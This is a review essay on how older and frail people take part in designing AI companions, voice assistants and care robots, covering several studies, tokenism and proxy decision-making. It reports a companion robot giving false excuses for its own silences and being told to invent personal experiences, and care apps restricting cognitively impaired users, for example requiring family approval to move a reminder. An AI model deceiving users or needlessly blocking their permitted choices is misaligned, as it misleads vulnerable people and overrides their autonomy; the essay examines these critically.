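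The team then made the robot speak Swedish, lengthened the pause to 1.8 seconds, and added a red light to show when it was not listening. Interruptions fell to about three per conversation. Irfan and colleagues attribute the drop to the light and a change in the robot's gaze, but nobody can tell how much each change helped because the team made so many at once and the participants were different.

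The robot still interrupted people in 24 of the 28 conversations, yet 71% of participants agreed that it had not interrupted them. They may not have noticed, or they may have been polite. People sometimes give the answers they think researchers want. For this reason, *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024) presents a scale that observers use to rate a person's enjoyment from video, turn by turn, and tests it on 25 of these conversations. Observers' ratings can add to what participants report, though a person may well enjoy a conversation with a robot that is misleading them.

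The researchers also noted outdated information and hallucinations (false statements a language model presents as fact). In the questionnaire afterwards, 57% of participants did not consider the robot ready for their homes.

The six earlier participants had complained that the robot had no opinions or interests of its own, so the team instructed the new version, called Linda, to talk about "her own experiences" as a friend would. This affected the robot's honesty, because a robot has no experiences of friendship or family life to recount. The team had also decided against using ChatGPT because its safety training made it say that it had no preferences or feelings, which would make the conversation less natural. Irfan and colleagues say that they did not intend to deceive anyone into thinking the robot was human, and their instructions did call Linda a robot. The participants had asked for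 better company, but the researchers decided that invented experiences were an acceptable way to provide it.

### Help with medicines

A project at Johns Hopkins University showed participants a working system before asking them for detailed requirements. *Voice Assistants for Health Self-Management* (Mahmood, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's five stages: interviews, a prototype, workshops, a revised version, and a trial in people's homes.

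The team first interviewed 21 people aged 66 to 94, including four couples. Many of their difficulties were with understanding medical information or keeping to a treatment. One participant did not read the doctor's follow-up instructions and sometimes found out later that they should have done something. Another arrived 20 minutes late for a stress test and had to rebook it. The team then connected GPT-4 to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The prototype explained aloud the written summary that a doctor provides after a visit and used it to set up medication reminders.

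Ten people tried the prototype in three workshops. They wanted it to group medicines taken at the same time of day and to handle irregular routines as well as regular ones. A person with five morning tablets would rather hear one reminder than five, and might not want it at seven on a day when they sleep until nine.

Finally, five people used the revised assistant at home. All of them went through the summary and created reminders, and they gave it an average of 85 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. With so few people, a single score 25 points lower would have reduced the average to 80. The questionnaire also measures ease of use, so it would not show what the assistant should do if a person ignores a reminder. Mahmood and colleagues list the lack of any plan for missed doses as one reason people do not take up existing devices.

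### A companion for memories

The most recent of these projects, from September 2026, began with the idea for Memory Box, a voice system that would prompt people to recall their past and store what they said. For *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) held individual 90-minute video sessions with 11 people aged 63 to 78. Participants discussed storyboards, sorted cards showing memories and personality traits, and drew up wish lists.

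The participants cared less about storage than about whether the system would listen, follow a story and know them the next time. Nearly all wanted it to be warm, but not to claim that it felt what they felt. The instructions for Linda in Stockholm would probably not have suited them. They also wanted to start conversations themselves. One said, "I would want to engage the device." But people in Stockholm had wanted the robot to greet them with the weather and offer the news. A designer cannot give the same user both an assistant that waits to be spoken to and one that starts conversations, and a medication reminder is useless unless the assistant speaks first.

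The team turned Memory Box into MeBo, which keeps memories from one conversation to the next. Its dashboard shows whether the user stated each stored item or MeBo inferred it, and users can correct or delete items and decide which relatives have access. Twenty other people, aged 66 to 78, then tried it in a single session. To simulate a year of use, they played an invented 65-year-old, Alex Mitchell, in eight scenarios while drawing on their own memories. The researchers had preloaded the account with details of Alex's family, a garden photograph and a wedding song.

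Participants gave MeBo a usability score of 87.75. On a scale from 10 to 50, their positive feelings rose from 39.8 before the session to 42.5 after it, and their negative feelings fell from 11.85 to 10.55. Loneliness did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so telling the same stories to a friend might have improved their mood just as much. Enjoying the session did not always make people want to use MeBo. When asked whether they would use it, seven of the 20 gave the highest possible rating and seven were neutral or negative.

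### What people noticed only in use

Some requirements came up only after people had used a working system. In Stockholm, the six early participants showed that people need to know when the robot has stopped listening. At Johns Hopkins, people asked for grouped reminders after trying the prototype. Participants who used MeBo wanted quicker replies and a less enthusiastic voice, and one thought that so many options might confuse older users.

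MeBo also led to a more important change, in what people wanted to leave their families. At the storyboard stage, most participants had liked the idea of leaving their stories in their own voice. Those who used the system and read their transcripts were often more selective. One chose not to share with family, saying, "There are parts of my life that my daughters aren't aware of." Another called the record of his conversations "the rough draft of me" and wanted to polish it before passing it on.

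The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because different people took part in the two stages of the MeBo project. The second group might have been just as selective if someone had shown them the storyboards. The 28 people in Stockholm imagined the robot and then used it, but the published analysis of their conversations covers only recordings and questionnaires, not the interviews that followed. For a proper comparison, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after use.

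Imagined requirements have the advantage of dating less quickly. Developers today learn little from complaints about how often GPT-3.5 repeated itself, but the wish for a robot to keep quiet when friends visit would apply to any model. Some technical faults persist, though, and Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) still found hallucinations and conversational breakdowns in their overview of care robots, *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*.

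A session of seven or 90 minutes is also too short to show what irritates people after a month. Researchers have begun to run longer trials at home. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes one in which older people lived with an ordinary Alexa before receiving a version with ChatGPT in the third week, so they could compare the two. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes another, still at an early stage, with people living independently in an assisted living community. The same researchers had previously worked with people with mild cognitive impairment and their carers, so their move to more capable AI coincided with a move away from participants with cognitive impairment.

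### Ends, trade-offs, rules and features

Besides rules and features, participants' requests contain ends, which are what people ultimately want, and trade-offs between those ends.

| | Companion robot (Stockholm) | Health assistant (Johns Hopkins) | MeBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Someone to talk to when alone | Understanding one's health and keeping to treatment | Being listened to while remembering |
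| Trade-off | Discussing an evening with friends, or keeping it private | Keeping to treatment, or following one's own routine | Leaving stories to the family, or keeping some from them |
| Rule | Stay quiet while friends are there | Give one reminder for medicines taken together | Wait for the user to start the conversation |
| Feature | Deleting something by voice | A spoken summary of a doctor's visit | A journal |

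Developers can build the features straight away and apply the rules almost as easily, but they need a rule before they can act on a goal such as keeping to treatment.

Developers choosing an assistant's values would benefit most from knowing which side of each trade-off older people prefer, but the studies are least conclusive on this. In most cases participants supported both sides, often in different parts of the discussion, and the researchers reported both. Qiu and colleagues describe one exception, a study in which older participants drew with a robot. The participants preferred to judge and approve the robot's suggestions rather than hand the decisions over to it. They clearly chose control over convenience, but judging whether they liked a picture is much easier than deciding whether to approve a change to a medication schedule.

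### When the user or the assistant is mistaken

Developers can learn little from these studies about what an assistant should do when somebody is wrong. None of the six scenes in Stockholm showed a person who had misremembered an appointment or misunderstood a doctor. The closest request was for a robot that could settle a factual dispute during a game.

MeBo normally accepts a user's correction and replaces what it had stored. That seems reasonable for childhood memories, since, as one participant remarked, "history can be retold many ways," but it would be risky for medicines. Suppose the woman with the pill box says she has taken her tablet, although the box has stayed shut all evening. She may have forgotten to take it, or taken one from a new packet. She may go without an anticoagulant if the assistant accepts what she says, or take a second dose if it contradicts her.

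Rahman and colleagues raise a related case in which the user has forgotten an event that both a relative and MeBo have on record. They propose that MeBo keep both accounts without challenging the user, and leave open whether a relative should step in.

An assistant that disagrees with people also needs a rule for when to stop. In one conversation in Stockholm, the robot repeatedly questioned a participant's views on UFOs, using exactly the same phrase, until the participant asked a researcher how to change the subject.

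Participants had even less opportunity to decide what an assistant should do about its own errors. During the seven-minute conversations, a fault sometimes left the robot silent. When people remarked on this, the language model generated a false excuse, such as "I was just trying to find information about the weather." Irfan and colleagues call these replies good repairs, presumably because the conversation continued. Some participants might have preferred to hear that something had gone wrong, and many people would surely insist on it from a medical assistant. A woman in one of the Stockholm groups had said that after bad news about someone's health, she would want the robot to tell her how long that person had to live.

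Qiu and colleagues report that few studies of care robots systematically describe how the robots fail, or how carers and clinicians should step in when a robot is uncertain. Workshops could help fill that gap by having a hidden researcher make a prototype announce the wrong time for a fictional person to take a tablet. Participants could then say whether they noticed the error, and whether they would want the prototype to apologise, explain the mistake, or tell a pharmacist.

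## When is participation only token?

Asking people how an assistant should handle its errors gives them influence only if somebody can still act on the answer. Tokenism can be hard to recognise, because a token workshop may use the same methods as a real one and participants may enjoy it just as much. *The Importance of User Involvement* (Fischer, Peine and Östlund, 2019) found three main consequences of involving older people in design: learning, changes to the design, and a stronger sense of participation. People can gain that sense of participation even if the design doesn't change.

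### Grading 15 AI projects

*Older adults' participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology* (Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 15 studies, published between 2015 and 2025, of technologies including companion robots, voice assistants, smart-home sensors and an exercise monitor. The reviewers noted the stages at which older people took part and graded how much say they had.

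A study was graded tokenistic if the team consulted older people symbolically and their input had no demonstrable influence on the design. It was graded consultative if older people's input informed decisions that the team controlled. The top grade, genuine co-design, required older people to share authority over design choices and have a documented influence on the final product.

Three studies received the top grade and nine were consultative. An Indian project, in which 15 people only tested an exercise monitor, was tokenistic throughout. The other two changed along the way. A smart-home project from Brazil and Italy, which relied heavily on personas, began as tokenistic and became consultative, while a Taiwanese one moved from consultation towards co-design.

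Dharmansyah and colleagues conclude that participation clustered at the first and last stages of design, but counting the entries in their list of studies gives a slightly different result.

| Stage | Studies with older participants (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Understanding people's lives | 14 |
| Defining the problem | 6 |
| Generating ideas | 7 |
| Building a prototype | 4 |
| Testing | 8 |

Older people took part most often in the first stage, by a clear margin, but only one more study included them in testing than in generating ideas. They were most often absent when teams built the prototype, which is when a general wish has to become a particular behaviour.

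The reviewers call cognitive impairment the main gap. Three studies of technology for people with cognitive impairment involved them mostly as testers or through proxies. The reviewers also list frailty as a gap but do not discuss it separately, and their table of studies does not show how many participants were frail.

### Does one workshop count as co-design?

The Stockholm study of companion robots received the top grade, although each of its 28 participants attended a single two-hour workshop. The researchers chose the scenes, led the discussion and wrote the recommendations. Irfan and colleagues describe a discussion without a vote or a veto, so it is hard to see which design choices the participants had authority over.

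The workshop participants' influence on a final product is also doubtful. The robot they tried afterwards already existed, and its changes had been prompted by the six earlier testers. The participants' wishes appear in the published recommendations, which the reviewers may have counted as the product. Still, "consultative" seems the better grade for the workshops under the review's own rules.

The review lists the later analysis of conversations with the same robot as a separate study with 34 participants, and gives it the top grade too. Those 34 are the 28 people from the workshops and the six earlier testers, so the three top grades come from only two projects. The other project, the Johns Hopkins voice assistant, is the only one of the 15 studies in which older people took part at all five stages.

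None of this means that the reviewers were careless. They disclosed that they had added the grades after registering their plan for the review. They could grade only what each team had published, and they found that teams often failed to report how older people had influenced the final decisions. A project that gave its participants real power but described it only briefly would receive too low a grade.

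Merkel and Kucharski (2019), in *Participatory Design in Gerontechnology*, had used a stricter standard in a review of 26 studies from 2012 to 2017. They propose four levels of involvement. People have no involvement if designers rely on assumptions or personas, and little if designers only survey or observe them. Involvement is medium if people can directly influence the design at a single stage, for example by evaluating a prototype. It is full only if people are equal partners at every stage and can influence the whole process, "including its termination".

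Merkel and Kucharski found that full involvement was rare. The Stockholm workshops would reach a medium level of involvement at most. For any study described as co-design, it is useful to ask whether participants could have stopped the project, because the answer is yes or no and does not depend on how favorably the researchers describe the partnership.

The two reviews differ on when older people take part. In the earlier one, most studies involved them in designing or testing prototypes, while in the later one they mostly described their lives. The comparison is rough because the reviews divide the design process differently and Merkel and Kucharski left out all studies with cognitively impaired people. *Effect of Active and Assisted Living technologies on psychosocial well-being*, a third review, from January 2026, suggests, as both others do, that older people have little part in development.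 It includes eight studies that examined users' experience or acceptance of a technology, but only three whose technology was developed with representatives of its future users.

### How participants lose influence

Some people lose their say before the first workshop, when the team recruits someone else in their place. Merkel and Kucharski found that teams often recruited through seniors' organisations, which risks leaving out people who are poor, less educated or living alone. One project they reviewed, on a kettle that helps people keep in touch, had 11 participants. Five were between 50 and 60 years old and qualified because they had a parent over 80. They could speak from experience about worrying over an elderly parent, but not about being that old. In Stockholm, healthy volunteers also stood in for frailer people when they described what a robot could do for people in their nineties.

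Even the right participants have little influence if the team has already chosen the technology. Bischof and Jarke (2021), in *Configuring the older adult*, say this is typical of many healthcare robotics projects, which start with a robot as the solution. This is partly because funding applications have to list tasks and milestones before the researchers have spent time with the people they want to help. If a team learns after six months that the residents would rather have another night nurse, it will find it hard to tell a funder to whom it has promised a working robot within 36 months.

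*The limits of participatory technology development* (Compagna and Kohlbacher, 2015) examines a three-year project that brought care robots into a care facility for older people. The project was meant to be participatory and used scenario-based design, in which designers write stories about how people might use a technology and revise them as they learn more. But according to Merkel and Kucharski, the developers ignored or bypassed what the various user groups told them.

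Participation was probably only token in WiMi-Care, a German project that Compagna (2011), in *Serviceroboter zur Haushalts- und Pflegeunterstützung*, presented at its closing workshop. The slides list two robots, Care-O-bot, supplied by the Fraunhofer IPA research institute, and CASERO, supplied by the company MLR-System. The care home contributed an analysis of its needs and a place to try the robots. After users had described their needs, designers wrote scenarios, developers judged what was technically feasible, and the designers adjusted the scenarios to fit. Users took part again in the pilot. Developers could reject a request as unfeasible, but the slides show no step at which residents or care workers could reject a robot.

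Researchers draw different lessons from such cases. Bischof and Jarke want older people to help define the problem before anyone picks a technology. Compagna, in a later work that Merkel and Kucharski cite, argues for involving users mainly in testing prototypes, because they have a better chance of affecting the result then. They may well have a better chance at that stage of changing how fast a robot moves or how it hands over a glass of water. They are much less likely to influence whether the home should have a robot, because that has usually been decided by the time a prototype exists.

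The way researchers set up a workshop also influences the answers. In *Design multiple*, Fischer, Östlund and Peine (2021) compared three arrangements of participatory workshops, one with researchers on ageing, one with care experts and one with older adults. Each produced a different version of what ageing is. Because the participants and the arrangement changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. But it suggests that a company could get a different picture of old age, and therefore a different product, by organising a different workshop.

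The setting can also affect how people behave. Bischof and Jarke cite a study in which older people testing technology presented themselves as weak or dependent to get help. A designer who takes this at face value will build for helpless people, and the product will seem to confirm that older people are helpless. The wording of a question can also limit what participants get to decide. If a facilitator asks the woman with the pill box, "How soon should the assistant tell your daughter?", she can only choose between one hour and four. She would have more say if the facilitator asked who, if anyone, should know.

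After the workshop, the team has to condense what people said, because nobody can design directly from 40 hours of recordings. Bischof and Jarke describe laboratory tests in which older people dealt with a technology in rich and varied ways, but the designers received little more than ratings of its "acceptance". In Neven's study of a health robot, the older testers made suggestions, but these played no part in later design work. Suppose a man says he would accept the medicine assistant as long as it never contacted his son, and then circles four out of five. The average rating goes up, but his condition is lost. The loss becomes serious when nobody can trace a rating back to the remark behind it.

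A company can overrule participants for commercial reasons even when its team has understood them. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports that an employee of a large AI company described an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants in one project. If a company can repeat a workshop until it likes the result and then publish only the last one, it can present the workshop as evidence for its plan even though participants had no chance to change that plan.

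Finally, a team may never tell participants what happened to their suggestions. The Emergence team could not bring people back to see its themes, and none of the 26 studies in Merkel and Kucharski's review asked the co-designers whether they were satisfied with the process and its results. One group of researchers cited in the review recommends agreeing on a proper ending, with mementoes, follow-up phone calls and home visits to look back on the work. These steps are considerate, and a memento may help someone with a poor memory recall having taken part. But participants also need to know what the team decided so that they can object if it misunderstood them.

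### Following one remark into a product

To show that a participant's remark had influence, a team would need evidence from before the workshop until well after the product went on sale. In an invented example, a woman at a workshop on a medicine assistant says, "Tell me before you tell my daughter."

| Point in the project | Evidence to keep | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the workshop | The behaviour the team plans | The assistant messages the daughter after a missed dose, without warning |
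| Transcript | The exact words and who said them | A frail woman of 83 without cognitive impairment asks for a warning |
| Analysis | The theme, with a link to the words | "Communication with family" |
| Decision | Who decided, and why | The product manager agrees to add a warning |
| Test | The same test before and after the change | The assistant warns her first in 0 of 100 simulated cases before, 98 after |
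| Later versions | The same test again | After an update, it warns her first in 71 of 100 |

Teams are most likely to leave out the first row, which records the original plan. Without it, nobody can tell whether participants changed the plan or only agreed with it. If the company already intended to warn the woman, her remark changed nothing, even if it appears prominently in the final report.

Her meaning could most easily get lost in the analysis. "Communication with family" covers her request, but it would equally justify sending more messages to the daughter. Someone can notice this by following the link back to her words.

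The last row matters more for AI products than for most others because an AI assistant, unlike a leather notebook, may behave differently once its developer replaces the underlying model. If the team tested only the first release, it would keep claiming it had granted her request while the assistant failed to warn people in 29 cases out of 100.

### Inside AI companies

Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023 about public participation in commercial AI labs. Nine worked on AI in industry and three were outside experts. Most favoured participation, but they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than ones they had used. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, who were generally specialists rather than members of the public.

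The interviewees gave mostly practical reasons for this. Participation takes time and money, and its value is hard to quantify for colleagues who think in terms of revenue. Many staff had no training in working with community groups. It was often unclear who in the company was responsible for participation, and employees who took it on might get no recognition. Companies also had little reason to publish what they did, since it might damage their reputation or reveal something a competitor could use.

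Some interviewees worried about participation-washing, in which a company uses participation to look responsible while the participants gain no power and may be doing unrecognised work. One described how consultation could become an excuse: "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Similarly, a company could invite six lively 70-year-olds to lunch and then say it designed its assistant with older people.

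The name of a method is a poor guide to whether participation is token, so a reader has to find out who made the decisions. Groves and colleagues sorted the methods that interviewees mentioned by the rungs of Arnstein's ladder, and put "participatory design" under citizen power but "co-design" under tokenism. Dharmansyah and colleagues, however, use "genuine co-design" for their highest grade.

Interviewees also found it harder to involve people when an AI system had no definite use. Product teams got clearer feedback because participants could picture the product. When one company brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, the exercise lacked focus, and the company saw no useful effect. Frail people can say a good deal about a medicine assistant that monitors a pill box, but it is harder to know what to ask them about a model that also writes software and plans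 holidays.

This evidence has clear limits. Groves and colleagues sent 47 direct invitations and recruited mainly people interested in participation or responsible AI. Both the remark about Black participants and the instruction to get a different answer came from the same interviewee, so the interviews show that such things happen but not how often. The interviews are also old by industry standards. ChatGPT came out halfway through them, and companies have since made assistants available to a far larger public.

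In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) examined the documents of four participatory AI projects in urban planning. The documents described participation mostly in narrative form and seldom included structured records that could follow a system from one version or supplier to the next. These were civic projects with participation as a stated aim, so commercial pressure cannot be the only reason contributions become untraceable.

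### Would the proposed remedies work?

One remedy is to involve older people before any workshop takes place. A lived-experience adviser works with a team over a longer period, drawing on personal experience of frailty, dementia or old age. In *Conversation for change*, Canadian academics and older research contributors report that such partnerships are rare, partly because of ageism and ableism (prejudice against disabled people). These prejudices keep older people out of research, and their absence reinforces the belief that they are uninterested in technology or unable to use it.

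An adviser could object to the question about how soon to tell the daughter while the team can still rewrite it. But advisers don't make the final decision. On one scale of engagement that Merkel and Kucharski describe, they rank between participants and decision makers. A person who is well enough to attend monthly meetings for three years may also end up as another stand-in for people who are too unwell to attend, and may gradually adopt the team's view of the project. Teams could reduce these risks by appointing several advisers, including some who dislike the technology. In the KITE project, Maureen and Alex would have been good candidates.

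A right to reject the project would give participants more power than any advisory role. It is the most direct way to stop teams from choosing the technology in advance, but only if participants can use it early. A funder could pay for a six-month first phase in which older people and researchers decide whether a device is needed at all, and release the rest of the money only if they decide it is. At the end of the third year, when a robot is already in place and salaries depend on it, the same right would give participants much less power.

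Companies are unlikely to let 12 people cancel a product, and one fair objection is that those 12 would be deciding for thousands of others, some of whom may want it badly. Mushkani proposes a narrower right that an organisation using an AI system could adopt. "Capability vouchers" would let authorised representatives of a community request, restrict or pause a particular function. After several complaints in a housing scheme, for example, residents' representatives could pause messages to relatives but leave the medication reminders running. However, a resident who counts on her son phoning when he is told she has missed a dose would lose that call because her neighbours objected to messages being sent to their own relatives.

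Pay lets people take part who could not otherwise afford the time or the help they need to attend, but it does not give them any authority. The Emergence vouchers came to at most about $7.50 an hour, while the researchers in the room were presumably on salaries. Mushkani would go beyond a single payment with "participation credits", which would reward people for as long as their contribution remained useful, for instance each time a test based on the woman's remark caught a faulty update. Mushkani also warns that compensation can lead to coercion, gaming and inequity. Someone who depends on the money may hesitate to recommend ending the project that provides it, so teams should pay the same whatever the participants conclude.

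Vouchers and credits are parts of the Participation Ledger, a larger proposal Mushkani made in February 2026. The ledger is a machine-readable record that links each contribution to the changes that followed in a system's data, instructions or safeguards, and to tests that anyone responsible can rerun on later versions. It also records how people were recruited, what they consented to, what they earned, and whether they spoke for themselves or as intermediaries for others. In one of the four urban projects, 29 people wrote 440 prompts for an image generator. A ledger would give each prompt an identifier, so an auditor could look up what changes, if any, followed from it.

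The ledger would help with several of the ways participants lose influence. An auditor could use it to see that healthy volunteers had spoken for frail people, trace a theme back to a remark, or notice that the medicine assistant had stopped warning people first. So far, though, Mushkani has derived the requirements from project documents, checked that the format works, and planned an evaluation. Nobody yet knows whether participants have more influence in projects that use a ledger.

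Keeping the record could become a formality. Mushkani warns that without enforceable rights, a project may record what a community says and still not let it affect the outcome when interests conflict. A company could truthfully log 200 accepted suggestions about font sizes and reminder tones, and none about who receives alerts. Villari and Scupelli similarly say in *Reframing Participation* that designers cannot treat inclusion as a procedural requirement. The record would be harder to keep just for show if it also had to list each request the company refused, the reason, and the name of whoever refused it.

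A public ledger could also reveal who said what in these workshops. Suppose the maker of the medicine assistant publishes that, in a workshop of 12 people, a frail woman of 83 wanted the assistant to warn her before contacting her daughter. Her daughter may well work out who said it. The public version would have to leave out such details, and someone independent of the company would need to see the full version to check that the remark was real.

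## Who speaks for a frail user?

The daughter who might recognise her mother's remark in a public record also bought the tablet, set it up and receives its messages. If her mother's health gets worse, she will probably arrange the care too. Many frail people depend on someone in this way. Companies and researchers control most of a design project, but a relative, a doctor or a care home often controls whether the design team can speak to the frail person at all.

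Physical frailty alone is not a reason for someone else to answer for a user. A woman who needs help to leave the house can still say what she thinks of a missed-dose alert, though she may speak more carefully if her daughter is in the room. Some people with cognitive impairment need help to answer, and a few cannot answer certain questions. For them, the design team has to decide whose answers to accept.

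### Invited, present and free to speak

Existing power relations can limit how much say older people get from co-design. *Moving sands of power?* starts from this problem and draws on 11 interviews with experts in Australia, where aged care law has recently changed. According to ARIIA's *Power dynamics*, a guide for the Australian care sector, the new Aged Care Act treats the older person as the one with the most power over their care. The guide describes the change as a move from "doing for" to "doing with". Under the Act, a resident may still depend on others to help her wash and dress.

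Researchers usually reach frail people through their carers. Berridge (2024), a social work researcher at the University of Washington, reports that carers are reluctant to involve people with dementia because the conversation is difficult, especially when the carer and the person disagree. A design team that recruits through these carers will tend to miss the people most likely to object to a device.

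People with dementia can also become less involved as a project goes on. Tiersen, Batey and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Home Sensing and Monitoring in Households With Dementia*, warn that smart homes may be used on people with dementia instead of by them. They first interviewed nine people with dementia and nine carers. In the last interviews, when there was finally a working system to criticise, they spoke to two people with dementia and ten carers who were taking part in a trial of the sensors.

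Other people in the room can also affect what a frail user says. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025), a member of the care staff accompanied three nursing home residents to a discussion. A familiar carer can reassure residents and repeat a question they missed. But suppose a resident would welcome a robot because one of the carers is rough with her. She is unlikely to say so in front of that carer's colleague, so the transcript would show that she liked the robot but not her reason.

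### Mothers and their adult children

Researchers can learn how much it matters who speaks for a frail user by asking users and their relatives the same questions separately. Berridge and Wetle did this with 18 American women who received home-delivered meals and ten of their adult children (*Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, 2019). The women were 61 to 95 years old, lived alone, had several chronic conditions and could not leave home without help. Berridge and Wetle did not measure frailty, and they asked the meal service not to invite anyone who seemed to have dementia.

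The interviews covered location tracking, activity sensors in the home and an always-on web camera. The interviewer described each device, at first as something for a fictional woman called Theresa, and asked participants to explain it in their own words. She then showed them seven cards, each naming a value such as safety, privacy or freedom, and asked how the device would affect each value.

Every mother could explain what each device collected, who would receive the information and how they would see it, though all ten children had expected their mothers not to understand. Seven did not think it important for their mothers to understand fully, and one daughter thought that the details would make a camera seem too imposing. Nine were confident that they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring, including one who said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

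The children liked all three technologies more than their mothers did. Whenever a mother and child disagreed about whether a device was acceptable, the child was the one in favour. Some of the children knew this. As a caregiver, one wanted a device but would have refused it in the mother's place. A design team that took this child's own opinion as the mother's would get the mother's view wrong, even though the child knew it.

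Ten pairs are too few to show how common such disagreements are, and the sample probably leaves out families on bad terms, because the mothers had to name the relative and agree to the contact. It is still striking that all ten children were wrong about their mothers' understanding, which the researchers could check. Most design projects don't check this, so if the daughter in the medicine case tells the company that her mother would never understand the alert settings, the company may well let the daughter control them.

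### A robot with some authority

In a nursing home, staff and relatives may both have views about what a resident should do. Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed 23 people about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk there with them: five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. For each of the robot's tasks, the interviewees picked the three most important of 14 values printed on cards.

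Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage a resident who refused therapy before it accepted the refusal, but they all agreed that the resident should have the last word. The groups agreed less about whether residents should return to their rooms alone. Some residents wanted to, but one carer said that certain residents cannot judge the danger, and that in such cases "safety comes first". Two relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority, or residents might not follow it. The residents associated respect with being allowed to assert their rights. The relatives were also protecting themselves, since all three disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family.

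Zhong and Schmiedel also counted how often participants mentioned each value. They mentioned competence most often, and autonomy much less often than trust or safety. But 13 of the 23 participants were carers or therapists, so a developer who treated these counts as a ranking of what frail people value would mostly learn what matters to staff.

Agreement among professionals can mislead in the same way. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues gave two dilemmas to carers and medical staff, but not to older people themselves. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older person who did not take their medicine despite a robot's reminders. They differed over an older person who wanted a fall-detecting camera in the bathroom to stop filming. The medical staff were inclined to respect the request, while the carers thought that watching was part of their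 duty.

### How AI systems restrict people with cognitive impairment

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe) who already use AI systems. They interviewed 31 of them directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each, and relied on a doctor or relative for the other 14. The systems included medical question-answering assistants, conversational memory training, health apps and companion chatbots. Some were built around a large language model, and others combined generative AI with fixed rules.

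Meng and colleagues identified five mechanisms by which these systems managed what people could do.

| Mechanism | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Limits what it says and how firmly | A man asked about his dizziness and got several possible causes and advice to contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | Involves a relative, carer or clinician before the user can act | A man had to show an answer to his daughter, who told him what to do |
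| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Prompts the user to remember and reason | Questions about a drawer helped a man recall where he had put his medicine |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Interrupts or limits conversation | A chatbot stopped and suggested that a man do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | Displays warnings, recording notices and permissions | A son chose which of his mother's settings to turn on |

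They say the third mechanism enables people to take part in thinking and deciding, while the other four protect them by restricting the system or bringing in someone else.

The second mechanism affected a 60-year-old man with mild impairment whose app asked whether he wanted to change the time of a reminder. "I thought I could just press it myself," he said. The app first required confirmation from his family, and then a scan of a second person's face. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this restricted him, but they also count it as a form of accessibility because it let the activity continue safely when doing it unaided was difficult. None of his quoted remarks suggests that he found changing the reminder difficult. Because the timing of some medicines matters, the app might reasonably have let him make small changes alone and required his relative only for larger ones.

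Almost all of the people with mild impairment described some conflict of this kind. A woman of 66 said that tasks she could once complete alone now took many steps and involved other people. A man of 67, the same one who had asked about his dizziness, objected to being told to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." But he accepted limits on what the system could claim, and trusted it more because it had not given him a diagnosis.

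Doctors and relatives mostly favoured the safeguards. They wanted predictable systems and someone accountable for decisions. Meng and colleagues conclude that having a system send every uncertain case to a carer already assumes that the carer should decide.

### When nobody complains

Meng and colleagues also found that the conflict between safety and autonomy became less visible as impairment deepened, and was almost absent from accounts of people with severe impairment. The researchers suggest several reasons. These people used AI less often and for simpler purposes, and may have expected less of it or found it harder to say what was wrong. Carers had also taken over the difficult steps. "We basically click for him, and he just follows," one carer said. The researchers warn that the absence of complaints does not show that the restrictions have no drawbacks.

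Their figures warrant even more caution than that. All 22 people with mild impairment spoke for themselves, as did nine of the 12 with moderate impairment. Doctors or relatives spoke for the other three and for all 11 people with severe impairment. Because others spoke more often for people with more severe impairment, the study cannot separate the effect of severity from the effect of who spoke.

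The analysis widened the gap, because Meng and colleagues drew conclusions about how people felt only from the 31 direct interviews. They removed or qualified any proxy's statement about a patient's inner state that went beyond what could be observed. This sensibly avoided attributing unsupported feelings to patients, but it also meant that resentment in a person with severe impairment could enter the data only if they showed it, for example by pushing a phone away, and their proxy was there and mentioned it. The article's table lists six doctors and eight relatives as proxies, though its text gives seven of each, and the doctors saw their patients mainly in clinics. The researchers would therefore have heard few complaints even if all 11 people had hated the restrictions.

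The nine people with moderate impairment who gave their own interviews offer a better test because the method was the same as for the mild group. Meng and colleagues report conflict for a large part of the moderate group, which suggests that people keep objecting while they can still be heard. But they quote only one of the nine, a man of 69 who had come to accept the restrictions. He said that he would once have been quite angry, but he could feel his brain declining, and "this kind of limited information is just right for me." Some people evidently do adapt, but his case is not evidence about the woman whose relative said, "She just does whatever she's told."

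To learn what happens as impairment progresses, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years. They could combine interviews, usage records and direct observation, noting signs of refusal as they would for process consent. Meng and colleagues recommend long-term studies and urge designers to seek out people with mild impairment while those people can still explain their objections.

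### How accurate are proxies?

Most evidence on how well proxies know a person's wishes comes from medicine. Researchers describe a situation in which the patient could not make decisions, ask the patient which treatments they would want, and separately ask the proxy to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

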